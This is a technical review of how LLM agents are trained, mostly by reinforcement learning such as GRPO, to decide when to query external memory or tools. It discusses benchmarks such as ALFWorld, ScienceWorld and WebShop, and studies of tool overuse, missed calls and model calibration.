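# Learning When an LLM Agent Should Query External Memory Instead of Acting from Its Own Knowledge

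## The choice between querying memory and acting from the model's own knowledge

An LLM agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. At each step it can act on the knowledge that training put into its weights, or it can first query an external store, such as a collection of documents or a record of its own earlier tasks. Querying takes time and fills the model's input with text that may be irrelevant, but an agent that never queries will guess at facts it lacks and repeat its errors. Older systems used a fixed rule or a separate trigger to decide when to query. Newer ones train the agent itself to decide, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from success and failure at the task.

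*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text simulation of furnished rooms where an agent does chores such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. The opening description lists the furniture but not what is inside the cupboards and drawers, so the agent has to find the apple before it can wash it. A language model can guess from its own knowledge that apples tend to be on a counter or in a fridge. If it finds none in either place, it can keep opening cabinets one by one, or it can query its memory for where apples turned up in earlier kitchens.

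Whether querying memory is better than acting from the model's own knowledge depends on what the memory holds. ALFWorld changes where objects are from task to task, so a note that the last apple was in cabinet 4 is nearly useless, while a note that apples in these kitchens are often in the bin might save the agent from opening ten containers. In *Ask Only When Needed*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a household episode in which a single query for procedural advice ended redundant searching, while a continuation from the same point without the query failed. They chose the episode as an illustration, so it shows that a query can help but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

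The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Here it is the language model itself, which takes the task and everything that has happened so far as input and outputs an action. Training changes the policy by changing the model's weights. *Parametric knowledge* is whatever the model can produce from those weights without looking anything up. *External memory* is any store outside the weights that the agent can query. A *query* is an action that sends a text request to that store and adds the reply to the agent's context, the text the model reads before choosing its next action. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same line between internal and external memory, but also counts the model's temporary computational states as internal.

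An agent can make two kinds of mistake when choosing whether to query memory. A *needless query* is one the agent would have done as well without, and papers call the habit of making them over-search or tool overuse. A *missed query* occurs when the agent acts without querying and a query would have helped, which papers call under-search. Both definitions are counterfactual because they depend on what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise. The log of a single episode records only what happened, which causes much of the difficulty in training the choice.

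### Querying as one action among others

An agent in a kitchen full of closed cupboards faces a partially observable Markov decision process. The world has a true state $s$ (where everything is), but the agent receives only a partial observation $o$ of it. Each action $a$ moves the world to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and a reward function gives a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) defines the aim as finding a policy from observations to text commands that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

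Nothing in this mentions memory. Cai and colleagues, whose system is called ProactAgent, bring it in by enlarging the set of actions:

$$\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{env}} \cup \mathcal{A}_{\text{ret}}$$

The agent chooses from two sets of actions. The first contains environment actions. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten in its prompt for an ALFWorld agent: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. The second contains queries of the form RETRIEVE($q$), where $q$ is a request in ordinary language. At step $t$, the policy reads the history $h_t = (x, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, where $x$ is the task, and outputs one action from either set. An environment action changes the world and returns a new observation, while a query leaves the world unchanged and adds the reply to the context before the next choice.

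ProactAgent's main loop runs for a limited number of steps and counts each memory query as one, so a query uses up a step the agent could have spent opening a cupboard. The advantage is that the design needs no separate gate or confidence threshold. Training that improves how the agent chooses cupboards can also improve how it chooses when to query and, since $q$ is free text, what to ask for.

### Fixed schedules and early triggers

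Agents did not always have this freedom. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the policy in a more general way, as $a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, \mathcal{Q})$, where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the task and $m_t$ is whatever memory has supplied at step $t$, possibly nothing. This covers systems in which something other than the agent decides when $m_t$ gets filled. The simplest of them retrieve once, at the start:

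$$m_t = \begin{cases} R(\mathcal{M}_0, o_0, \mathcal{Q}) & t = 0 \\ \varnothing & t > 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $R$ is the retrieval procedure and $\mathcal{M}_0$ is the memory at the start of the task. In the kitchen, the agent would receive some notes on apples and washing before its first move. If it later found the counter and the fridge empty, it could not query memory for more.

The opposite schedule is to retrieve at every step, even when the agent is only carrying the apple to the sink. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe similar systems for writing long texts, which retrieve after every sentence, every few words or even every token (one of the word fragments a language model reads and writes). They object that a fixed interval often falls at the wrong place, and that a query based on the text already written may have little to do with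 the information needed next.

Task outcomes cannot improve either schedule, because neither has anything to adjust. Both can still be useful. Jiang and colleagues accept that retrieving once is enough for short factual questions, where the question states everything the model needs to find. *Evolve* (2026), a system for small language models, is designed to do all its retrieval before the model starts to write. ProactAgent also retrieves once at the start of each task, and leaves only the later queries to the policy.

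Between 2023 and 2024, three systems replaced fixed retrieval schedules with retrieval only when a condition was met. The best known is FLARE, from Jiang and colleagues. The model drafts its next sentence without any documents. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least $\theta$, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it turns the draft into a search request, fetches documents and has the model rewrite the sentence. With $\theta = 0$ it never retrieves, and with $\theta = 1$ it retrieves for every sentence. FLARE requires no training and matched or outperformed the fixed schedules on four question-answering and summarisation tasks.

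FLARE's threshold rule assumes that low probability signals missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that large models are fairly well calibrated, but a model that is confidently wrong will not trigger a query, and the assumption seems even weaker for an agent. A model that finds cabinets 3 to 8 equally promising will give each a low probability whether or not the memory contains anything about cabinets. Low confidence describes only the model, but the value of a query also depends on what the memory contains. Jiang and colleagues chose FLARE's settings using results on a development set, but the rule does not change in response to later successes or failures.

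In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to generate special tokens, including a "retrieve" token that indicates whether to retrieve documents and can take the values yes, no and continue. For thousands of sample texts, they asked GPT-4 whether retrieving external documents would improve the response. They then trained a smaller critic model on these answers, and it matched GPT-4's judgements more than 90% of the time for most token types. The critic inserted tokens throughout a large training corpus, and the final model learned to produce them by ordinary next-word prediction.

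The labels record the judgements of GPT-4, and then the critic, about a piece of text, rather than whether the model in training, which has less parametric knowledge, would have answered correctly without retrieval. A model that learned the labels perfectly would reproduce the critic's judgements of when documents help, including its mistakes. Users can raise or lower the probability at which the token triggers a search, but that changes how often the model searches across all questions and doesn't correct bad judgements about a particular kind of question.

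*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to learning from results. It puts a small classifier in front of the language model to sort questions by difficulty. "Paris is the capital of what?" needs no retrieval, while a question about when the people who captured one town arrived in the region around another takes four steps of reasoning and needs several rounds of retrieval. To train the classifier, Jeong and colleagues ran three strategies on each training question (no retrieval, one round, many rounds) and labeled the question with the simplest strategy that answered correctly. When all three failed, they chose the label by the question's source, using one round for datasets built around single documents and many rounds for datasets built around several.

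Cai and colleagues object that systems of this sort get no feedback on whether a particular retrieval improved the result. This criticism is fair for FLARE and Self-RAG but slightly unfair for Adaptive-RAG, whose labels come partly from whether answers were correct. Still, each label applies to a whole strategy, so the classifier cannot learn from it which of five retrievals mattered. The classifier also decides only once, before the model starts writing, so it cannot respond to anything the model discovers later. This may be tolerable for a question with a fixed answer, but an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen learns most of what bears on the decision after the task has begun.

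### From a document collection to an experience store

All three triggers were developed for text generation with a document collection such as Wikipedia, which doesn't change as the model answers questions. An *experience store* is a different kind of external memory. It holds facts, episodes and advice distilled from the agent's earlier tasks, and it grows as the agent works. Hu and colleagues use this contrast to separate agent memory from classical retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model is given documents before it answers. They acknowledge that the distinction has blurred, since many systems described as agent memory are tested on question answering over long documents.

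The value of querying an experience store changes as the agent works. On the first task the store is empty, so every query is needless, but a hundred tasks later the same query might be the best move available. Training also changes the agent's weights, and with them what it needs help with. A rule for when to query can therefore become outdated, a problem that a classifier of question difficulty doesn't face. Retrieval also gets harder as the store grows, because each query has more candidate entries. ProactAgent's store has no upper limit, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that its growth could make retrieval less precise over long use.

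The choice is harder and more consequential in long episodes. A system like Adaptive-RAG makes one decision per question, but an agent that can query or act at each of 30 steps has $2^{30}$ possible patterns of querying, more than a billion, and often learns only at the end whether it succeeded. Irrelevant replies can also have lasting effects. ProactAgent appends each reply to the context, so an irrelevant note from step 3 can still distract the model at step 29, whereas FLARE discards documents from earlier retrievals to stay within the model's input limit. An agent that fails to query early may also spend the remaining steps rediscovering something its memory already contained.

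### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, a reward scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices in better attempts more probable. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the current policy. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the task succeeded, while a *process reward* scores a particular decision inside the rollout, such as a query. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu et al., 2025) describes how search agents moved from hand-written prompts and supervised examples to reinforcement learning. Prompts do not adapt to unfamiliar tasks, and neither prompts nor supervised examples let an agent find a better strategy by itself.

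A raw reward says little without a standard of comparison: success on an easy task is no great achievement. The long-dominant algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets its standard from a second neural network that predicts how much reward to expect, and this network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* or GRPO, which has since become common in work on querying. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and compares each rollout with the rest of its group:

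$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The number $A_i$ is the *advantage* of rollout $i$. With an outcome reward, every token that the model wrote in that rollout receives the same advantage. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

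where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated policy gives to a token divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Raising $\rho$ pays when the advantage is positive and lowering it pays when the advantage is negative. The clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho$ far from 1 in a single update, and the last term penalises drift from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same policy.

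If an agent attempts the apple task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If the agent queries its memory during a success for how to wash an apple, which it already knows, that needless query gets +1.73 like every other action in the rollout. A query made at the right moment gets −0.58 if the agent then runs out of steps and fails. Over thousands of rollouts these errors partly cancel, because useful queries should appear more often in successes than in failures, but the signal is still noisy. When all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero, so an outcome reward alone does not train the agent to give up needless queries in tasks it always solves.

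GRPO also can't compare trajectories with and without queries if the policy never queries, which is one reason many teams begin with a *cold start*, a short round of supervised training on example trajectories. Process rewards address the noise more directly. *DeepSeekMath* included a version for mathematics that scores each reasoning step and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Applying this to memory requires a way to score individual queries.

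### Four recurring environments

Most of the interactive evidence comes from four simulated environments. ALFWorld, the source of the apple example, has six types of household task and 3,553 training tasks. Shridhar and colleagues test agents on 140 further tasks in rooms that appeared in training and 134 in new rooms.

ScienceWorld has 30 elementary-science tasks, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The agent works in ten connected locations and can take 25 types of action. Wang and colleagues score each attempt from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for subgoals.

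*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. It scores the final purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the instruction. The shop's search box takes free text, but using it moves the agent to a new page, so a search counts as an environment action and not as a query to memory.

StuLife comes from *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the people behind ProactAgent. StuLife simulates a student's years at college as a chain of linked tasks, where what the agent learns early affects how well it can do later. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, scored 17.9 out of 100 on StuGPA, the paper's combined measure.

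## When a query is worth its cost, and how models misjudge it

A query is worth making when it raises the agent's chance of success by more than it costs. If $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, and $S$ is 1 when the task ends in success and 0 when it doesn't, the value of a query $q$ is

$$V(q \mid h_t) = \mathbb{E}[S \mid h_t,\ q] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid h_t,\ \text{no query}] - c$$

Here $c$ is the query's cost in money, computing and waiting, expressed in the same units as success. At $c = 0.04$, the agent's operator would consider the query worthwhile if it brought more than four extra successes per hundred tasks. The cost leaves out the step that the query uses up and the clutter it adds to the context, because both already lower the expected success after the query.

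Take the agent that is looking for an apple, and suppose its memory holds something relevant half the time. A relevant reply raises the chance of success by 0.3, an irrelevant one lowers it by 0.1, and the query costs 0.04:

$$0.5 \times 0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.1 - 0.04 = 0.06$$

So the agent should query, but not if memory were relevant less than 35% of the time. An agent that knew beforehand whether memory held anything relevant would do much better, since it would query only in the half of cases where it did and gain $0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.04) = 0.13$ on average.

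A bad reply from a tool can do a lot of harm. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), 14 models received corrupted replies from a web search, a second language model or a code executor. They adopted the wrong search results 68% of the time, and the corrupted replies often led them to wrong answers on questions they got right without any tool.

A correct and relevant reply can be worth nothing if the agent would have acted the same way without it. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures how much a reply matters to the decision, using a benchmark in which agents ask people questions. Each decision is an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute how much worse the agent's plan may become if a fact stays hidden. Facts that leave the plan unchanged serve as controls. Most agent tasks have no such solver, so researchers have to estimate the value of a query from the results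 of many attempts.

### Querying now, later or never

The sum above compares querying now with never querying, but the agent can usually also act first and query afterwards. Suppose it can look in the fridge at a cost of 0.01 and learn from the contents whether memory will be relevant. It then queries only if memory will be relevant, and gains $0.13 - 0.01 = 0.12$. Querying at once is still better than never querying, but it gains 0.06 less than looking first. Looking first is worse than querying at once only if the look costs more than 0.07, as it might for an agent with few steps left.

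Anyone who measures the value of a query therefore has to decide what the agent may do when that query is withheld for comparison. Cai and colleagues replay the episode and block the query only at the step in question. If the agent can make the same query one step later, a useful query may look nearly worthless, because the agent loses little by the delay.

Waiting to query doesn't help before an action that the agent cannot undo, such as the purchase that ends a WebShop task, so the value of querying now returns to 0.06. If the agent could have recovered from an ordinary mistake but not from this one, a relevant reply might add 0.5 instead of 0.3, which raises the value to 0.16. But misleading advice can also do more damage when the action is irreversible. If the loss from an irrelevant reply grows from 0.1 to 0.3, the value falls back to 0.06. Always consulting memory before an irreversible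 step is therefore a good rule only if the memory seldom misleads.

### Estimating what a model already knows

An agent sees only the result of the choice it makes, but researchers can test both querying and not querying. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions under three conditions, in which the model had no tool, had to use one, or could choose whether to use it. The tool was a web search or a calculator. They distinguish *need*, which is whether the model falls short without the tool, from *utility*, which is how much its score changes when it uses the tool. Need limits utility because a model that succeeds 90% of the time without a tool can gain at most 10 percentage points from using one.

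In one of their tasks, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, described 500 people and things that users had mentioned in real chats. When its unaided description was poor or middling, a web search improved factual accuracy in 44% of cases and almost never reduced it. When the description was already good, the search made it worse in 32% of cases. Some of that decline may be noise, since a score in the top bracket can fall but not rise.

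GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on this task without search, 0.86 when it had to search and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Taking the better result for each question, with or without search, would have given 0.94. No agent could reach that score, because it depends on choosing after seeing the results and so counts lucky answers as good decisions, but there is clearly room to improve on 0.85 by choosing better when to search.

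The *knowledge boundary* is the line between what a given model can solve from parametric knowledge and what it cannot. To find it, researchers sample many answers to a question with all tools switched off and count how many are right:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ to question } x \text{ is correct}]$$

This estimates the middle term of the value formula for an agent that never gets help. Its standard error is at most 0.16 with ten samples and 0.016 with 1,024. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024.

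Turning the estimate into a boundary requires a threshold, and researchers disagree about where to set it. Zeng and colleagues place a question inside the boundary if at least one of the 1,024 answers is right. That is lenient for competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, since 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, use a stricter rule, under which the model needs a tool if any of ten answers is wrong. By that rule, a model would "need" a tool on about 40% of the questions it has a 95% chance of answering correctly. The value calculation uses $\hat{p}$ directly, along with a matching estimate with the tool, so it needs no threshold.

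Whatever the threshold, which questions need a query depends on the model. On the same 4,000 arithmetic questions, Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14%, Qwen3-4B for 21%, Llama-3.1-8B for 41% and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. When the models differ on a question, a single label for whether it needs a tool will be wrong for some of them.

Training also changes which problems a model can solve without tools. Zeng and colleagues report that, without tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved nine of 60 competition problems in at least half of its attempts, and ReTool-7B, a version of the model after reinforcement learning with Python, solved one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can lose unaided skill while it learns to use a tool. Labels made before training would not reflect that loss. In an interactive task, the estimate also depends on the agent's current state,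 so each state needs its own set of complete continuations. Running 1,024 of them at every step of every episode would take far more compute than answering a mathematics question 1,024 times.

### The Tool-Overuse Illusion

Zeng and colleagues used these estimates to test whether models call tools where they lack knowledge. They tested 16 models on mathematics with a Python interpreter. They accessed six of the models online: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6. Another six were open Qwen and Llama models. The last four were trained to use tools through reinforcement learning: SimpleTIR-7B, ZeroTIR-7B, ReTool-7B and ReTool-32B.

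Each model first attempted each of the 1,319 school problems in the GSM8K test eight times without tools. A problem counted as easy for a model if it got the problem right in at least half the attempts. The model then received the interpreter and was free to use it or not.

| Group of models | Calls per easy question | Change in accuracy with tools, easy questions | Change in accuracy with tools, hard questions |
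|---|---|---|---|
| Online interfaces | 0.53 | −6.8 points | +29.6 points |
| Open models | 0.86 | −14.5 points | +1.5 points |
| Trained to use tools | 1.42 | −3.3 points | +10.8 points |

The three groups averaged about 0.93 needless calls per easy question, with individual models ranging from 0.09 for GLM-4.6 to 3.09 for ReTool-32B. Hard questions drew only 0.05 to 0.15 more calls each than easy ones. Access to the interpreter lowered accuracy on easy questions in all three groups, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra text that the calls add to the context.

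These figures probably overstate the problem. A model that solves a question half the time could well benefit from a tool call, but the study counts every such call as needless. Zeng and colleagues also appear to use the same eight attempts both to sort the questions and to measure accuracy without tools. Questions the model got right by luck then enter the easy group with inflated scores, which would tend to fall on a second try with or without Python. Some entries also look like measurement errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 is reported to have failed more than half the time on 959 of the 1,319 problems, compared with 227 for a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

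They also pooled GSM8K with the 60 competition problems, took 1,024 unaided answers to each question, and grouped the questions by the share of right answers. Python calls did not become rarer as that share rose, though they should have. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per question where it already answered correctly more than 80 or 90% of the time (the paper gives both thresholds), and above about 80%, Python made it less accurate. Python helped this model most on questions it solved 20 to 40% of the time. On the questions they were least able to solve alone, those below 20%, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call at all. The figure of 2.2 is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where Qwen3-8B made 0.56 calls per easy question, but the flat pattern recurs across models.

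Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models underestimate what they know, which they call a "knowledge epistemic illusion". The other is the reward. They write the condition for a worthwhile call as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{own knowledge}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

where $R$ is the reward for a right answer, $\Delta C$ the extra cost of the call and $\lambda$ the weight that training puts on cost. An outcome reward sets $\lambda$ to zero, so even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a call. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per competition problem. Free calls cannot be the whole story, though. They explain why a model calls a tool that makes no difference, but a call that lowers accuracy also lowers the outcome reward.

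Zeng and colleagues tried to correct the misjudged boundary with *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. They sampled 1,024 attempts at each GSM8K training problem and preferred correct answers that used at most about one call over attempts that used many. ReTool-32B then made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by about 3%. Qwen3-8B made only 22.7% fewer calls and gained about 1%, and on the 30 competition problems of 2024 its accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, a difference of three problems. ReTool-32B saved calls mostly on easier problems, as it should, going from 2.5 calls to 0.5 on GSM8K but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on the hardest set.

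They changed the reward to penalize calls. In each group of 32 rollouts, a right answer with the fewest calls earned the full reward, and other right answers lost 0.05 per call. Applied to models already trained with outcome rewards, the penalty cut calls by 66.7% for the 7B model (from 5.1 to 1.7 per question) and by 60.7% for the 32B model (from 2.8 to 1.1). However, the 32B model's benchmark results average 2.6 calls at the start, not 2.8, which would make its cut about 58%. Accuracy fell 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose 0.9 points for the 32B model. The penalty applies to useful calls as well as needless ones, and the 7B model's accuracy on the 2024 competition problems fell from 40% to 36% as its calls halved.

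These findings cover only mathematics with a code interpreter, and Zeng and colleagues accept that they may not carry over to search engines or other tools. Memory queries differ because an experience store may return advice that doesn't fit the task, such as advice about the wrong kitchen, whereas Python returns the exact value of whatever expression the model writes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the figures for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 describe an earlier generation.

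### SMART, an earlier account of the same problem

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2025) had already defined a tool overuse rate. If a model can answer a share $\alpha$ of all questions without tools, and calls a tool anyway on a share $\beta$ of those, the rate is $\alpha\beta$. On GSM8K, the rate was 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B. XAgent and AgentGPT, two agent systems built on GPT models, were instructed to call tools only when necessary. On 50 problems that needed no tools, they still called them repeatedly and took about ten times as long as GPT alone. A model that learns to answer more questions without tools will have a higher overuse rate if $\beta$ stays the same, because $\alpha$ rises.

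As a remedy, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o break more than 3,000 questions into steps, label each step as one for the model's own knowledge or for a tool, and explain why. The questions covered mathematics, changing facts and what a user really wants. Models trained on these examples used tools 24% less on average and improved their scores by 37%. The largest gains came on the questions about what users want, where most of the models made more tool calls than before. Results in mathematics were mixed. Llama-3.1-8B's overuse rate fell from 66% to 38% on GSM8K but barely changed on the harder MATH problems, and one Mistral model lost six points of accuracy there.

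Like the labels in Self-RAG, GPT-4o's labels do not reflect the knowledge limits of the model trained on them. Qian and colleagues also noticed the opposite failure, in which GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama sometimes did not use tools they needed.

### Do models underestimate themselves?

Zeng and colleagues infer low self-confidence from the number of calls, but researchers who ask models directly tend to find overconfidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline paid tasks, winning a dollar for success and losing one for failure. Their choices made sense given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted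 too many tasks that they failed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had just finished its tasks estimated its success rate at 77%, when the actual rate was 22%.

The two findings are compatible because the decision to call a tool depends on the difference between the model's expected success with the tool and without it. If a model overestimates its success without the tool by $e_0$ and its success with the tool by $e_1$, it overestimates the tool's benefit by $e_1 - e_0$. A model can therefore be far too confident in its own knowledge and still call too often, if $e_1$ is larger than $e_0$. Barkan and colleagues measured overall confidence and Zeng and colleagues measured calls, but neither measured the difference.

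Some models call tools too rarely. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 questions from fields such as medicine and finance. A quarter of the questions needed no tool. Seventeen of the models made needless calls on fewer than 2% of those, but skipped the tool on 12 to 29% of the questions that required it. The other two, both Llama-3.1 models, called a tool on 78% and 98% of the questions that needed none. The prompts told the models when to call a tool, which may partly explain why most made so few needless calls.

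Even a single model doesn't always err in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues compared the tool calls that four models made against the calls each model needed. The models had a calculator for arithmetic and a search engine for TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Arithmetic, needless calls | Arithmetic, missed calls | TruthfulQA, needless calls | TruthfulQA, missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
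| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Their strict definition of need inflates the number of missed calls, but it cannot explain why Qwen3-8B calls too often on arithmetic and too rarely on facts while Qwen3-4B does the opposite. Search agents also make both errors. *Search Wisely* (2025) found that R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two models trained to search with reinforcement learning, could have answered correctly without searching in 20% and 28% of their search steps, respectively. In the steps where they didn't search, they were wrong 63% and 34% of the time. Not all of these errors are missed queries, since a search might not have found the answer either.

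Pushing models to make fewer calls on every task will therefore reduce unnecessary calls but also make models skip more of the calls they need. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. The models made fewer calls on both easy and hard tasks. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task.

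Models' poor decisions about when to use a tool may come less from what they know about themselves than from how they act on it. Sun and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on six models' internal activations, just before each model began its reply, to predict whether it would need a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96% of the time. Cheng and colleagues found a similar signal, though it was weaker on factual questions, and traced most wrong decisions to cases where the signal was right but the model didn't follow it. When they let the classifier force or block the call, Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions in arithmetic fell from 42% to 9%. This counts against the idea that the errors come from an illusion about knowledge, since the models' activations register the need for a tool well enough, but their decisions to call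 one are partly independent of that signal.

That signal covers only part of the decision to query memory. Wu and colleagues trained similar classifiers and found that the need for a tool call was fairly easy to predict, but the call's benefit, which also depends on what the tool will return, was not.

Nearly all of these results come from questions with a fixed answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) studied interactive tasks in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld's text games. A Qwen2.5-7B agent stated its probability of eventual success at every step. Before training, it gave a step from a successful episode higher confidence than a step from a failed one only 46 to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Training against the final outcomes raised this to 68 to 85%, though in ALFWorld and TextWorld a formula that used only the step number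 and output length did at least as well.

When Hathidara trained the agent live in ALFWorld, it learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it remained much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent deciding at step 12 whether to query its memory needs the second skill, because its decision can still change the attempt but not the task.

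## Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Supervised training gets the agent to write some valid queries, which reinforcement learning can then build on. Without it, the agent may never query its memory, or may write queries that the system cannot parse.

Suppose an untrained agent writes a valid query in 1% of its rollouts. A GRPO group of eight rollouts then contains a query only $1 - 0.99^8 \approx 8\%$ of the time. Rewards must also vary within the group, or every advantage is zero. Cai and colleagues measured 2% success on ScienceWorld for an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the model they later turned into ProactAgent. At that rate, at most 15% of groups of eight contain a success, and fewer if the successes cluster on the easy tasks. Supervised training on examples raised the success rate to 19.5%, which increases the upper bound to 82%. Partial credit for subgoals would reduce the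 problem, but an outcome reward still provides very little training signal when the agent almost never succeeds.

### Two recipes

ProactAgent's cold start uses successful trajectories from the training tasks. Cai and colleagues want it to teach the agent the interaction format, the valid actions and the tags that mark a query. StuLife has no training tasks, so the agent skips the cold start there and has to improve from its own attempts.

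In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for ALFWorld and WebShop that rewrites what its memory returns before acting on it. For each benchmark, they took 200 recorded trajectories from AgentGym, a public collection of agent tasks and solutions, and inserted a query into each at a random step in the middle. GPT-5.1 wrote the query after reading the task and everything up to that step. It also wrote the reply by condensing the same trajectory into reusable advice.

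Another 200 examples per benchmark prepare the agent to write its own memory entries later. Each pairs a finished trajectory with a GPT-5.1 summary that describes a type of situation and gives a principle for dealing with it. The model went through the combined examples twice, which is far less training than the reinforcement learning that followed.

### What random placement teaches

Random placement means that the examples carry almost no information about when to query. If each of $n$ steps is equally likely to receive the query, then the chance that it appears at step $t$, given that it hasn't appeared yet, is

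$$P(\text{query at } t \mid \text{no query before } t) = \frac{1}{n - t + 1}$$

With 20 possible steps, this probability is 5% at the first step and 10% at the eleventh. It depends on the number of steps left, but not on whether the agent is lost. A model that imitated these examples perfectly would query once per task, at an arbitrary step. It would still learn how to write a query and something about what to ask for, because GPT-5.1 fitted each request to the situation.

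Every inserted query is needless in the sense defined earlier, because the steps that follow it come from an episode in which the agent did just as well without a query. The examples also make memory look more reliable than it is. Each reply comes from the same episode, so it always fits the task, whereas a real experience store will often return a note about a different kitchen. An agent trained only on these examples would have little chance to learn when to disregard a reply.

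Wu and colleagues say that the supervised stage is meant to teach the protocol, not the skill. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to prefer retrieval when it is uncertain how to proceed, which gives it a hint about timing. The agent has to learn the rest through reinforcement learning.

Trajectories in which the agent chose when to query would be somewhat better if the builder kept only the successful ones, because this would remove some of the queries that misled the agent. But needless queries in successful episodes would stay in the data, and successful episodes never show an agent failing because it didn't query. Teaching the timing directly would require examples of both querying and not querying from similar states, labelled by which choice worked better for the model being trained, and neither recipe includes these.

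### How much the stage adds

The clearest evidence that a cold start helps in an interactive task comes from ProactAgent. When Cai and colleagues left this stage out, success on ScienceWorld fell from 70.5% to 59.5%, and the average episode grew from 17.2 rounds to 29.0. Both agents had fixed weights during testing. Success fell less when they removed ProactAgent's reward for useful queries (to 65.0%) or replaced its structured experience store with a simpler one (to 62.5%). All their ScienceWorld success rates are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test tasks and therefore a gap of about 22 tasks between the agents with and without the cold start. The choice of test tasks probably doesn't explain a gap that large, though a second training run might give a different one.

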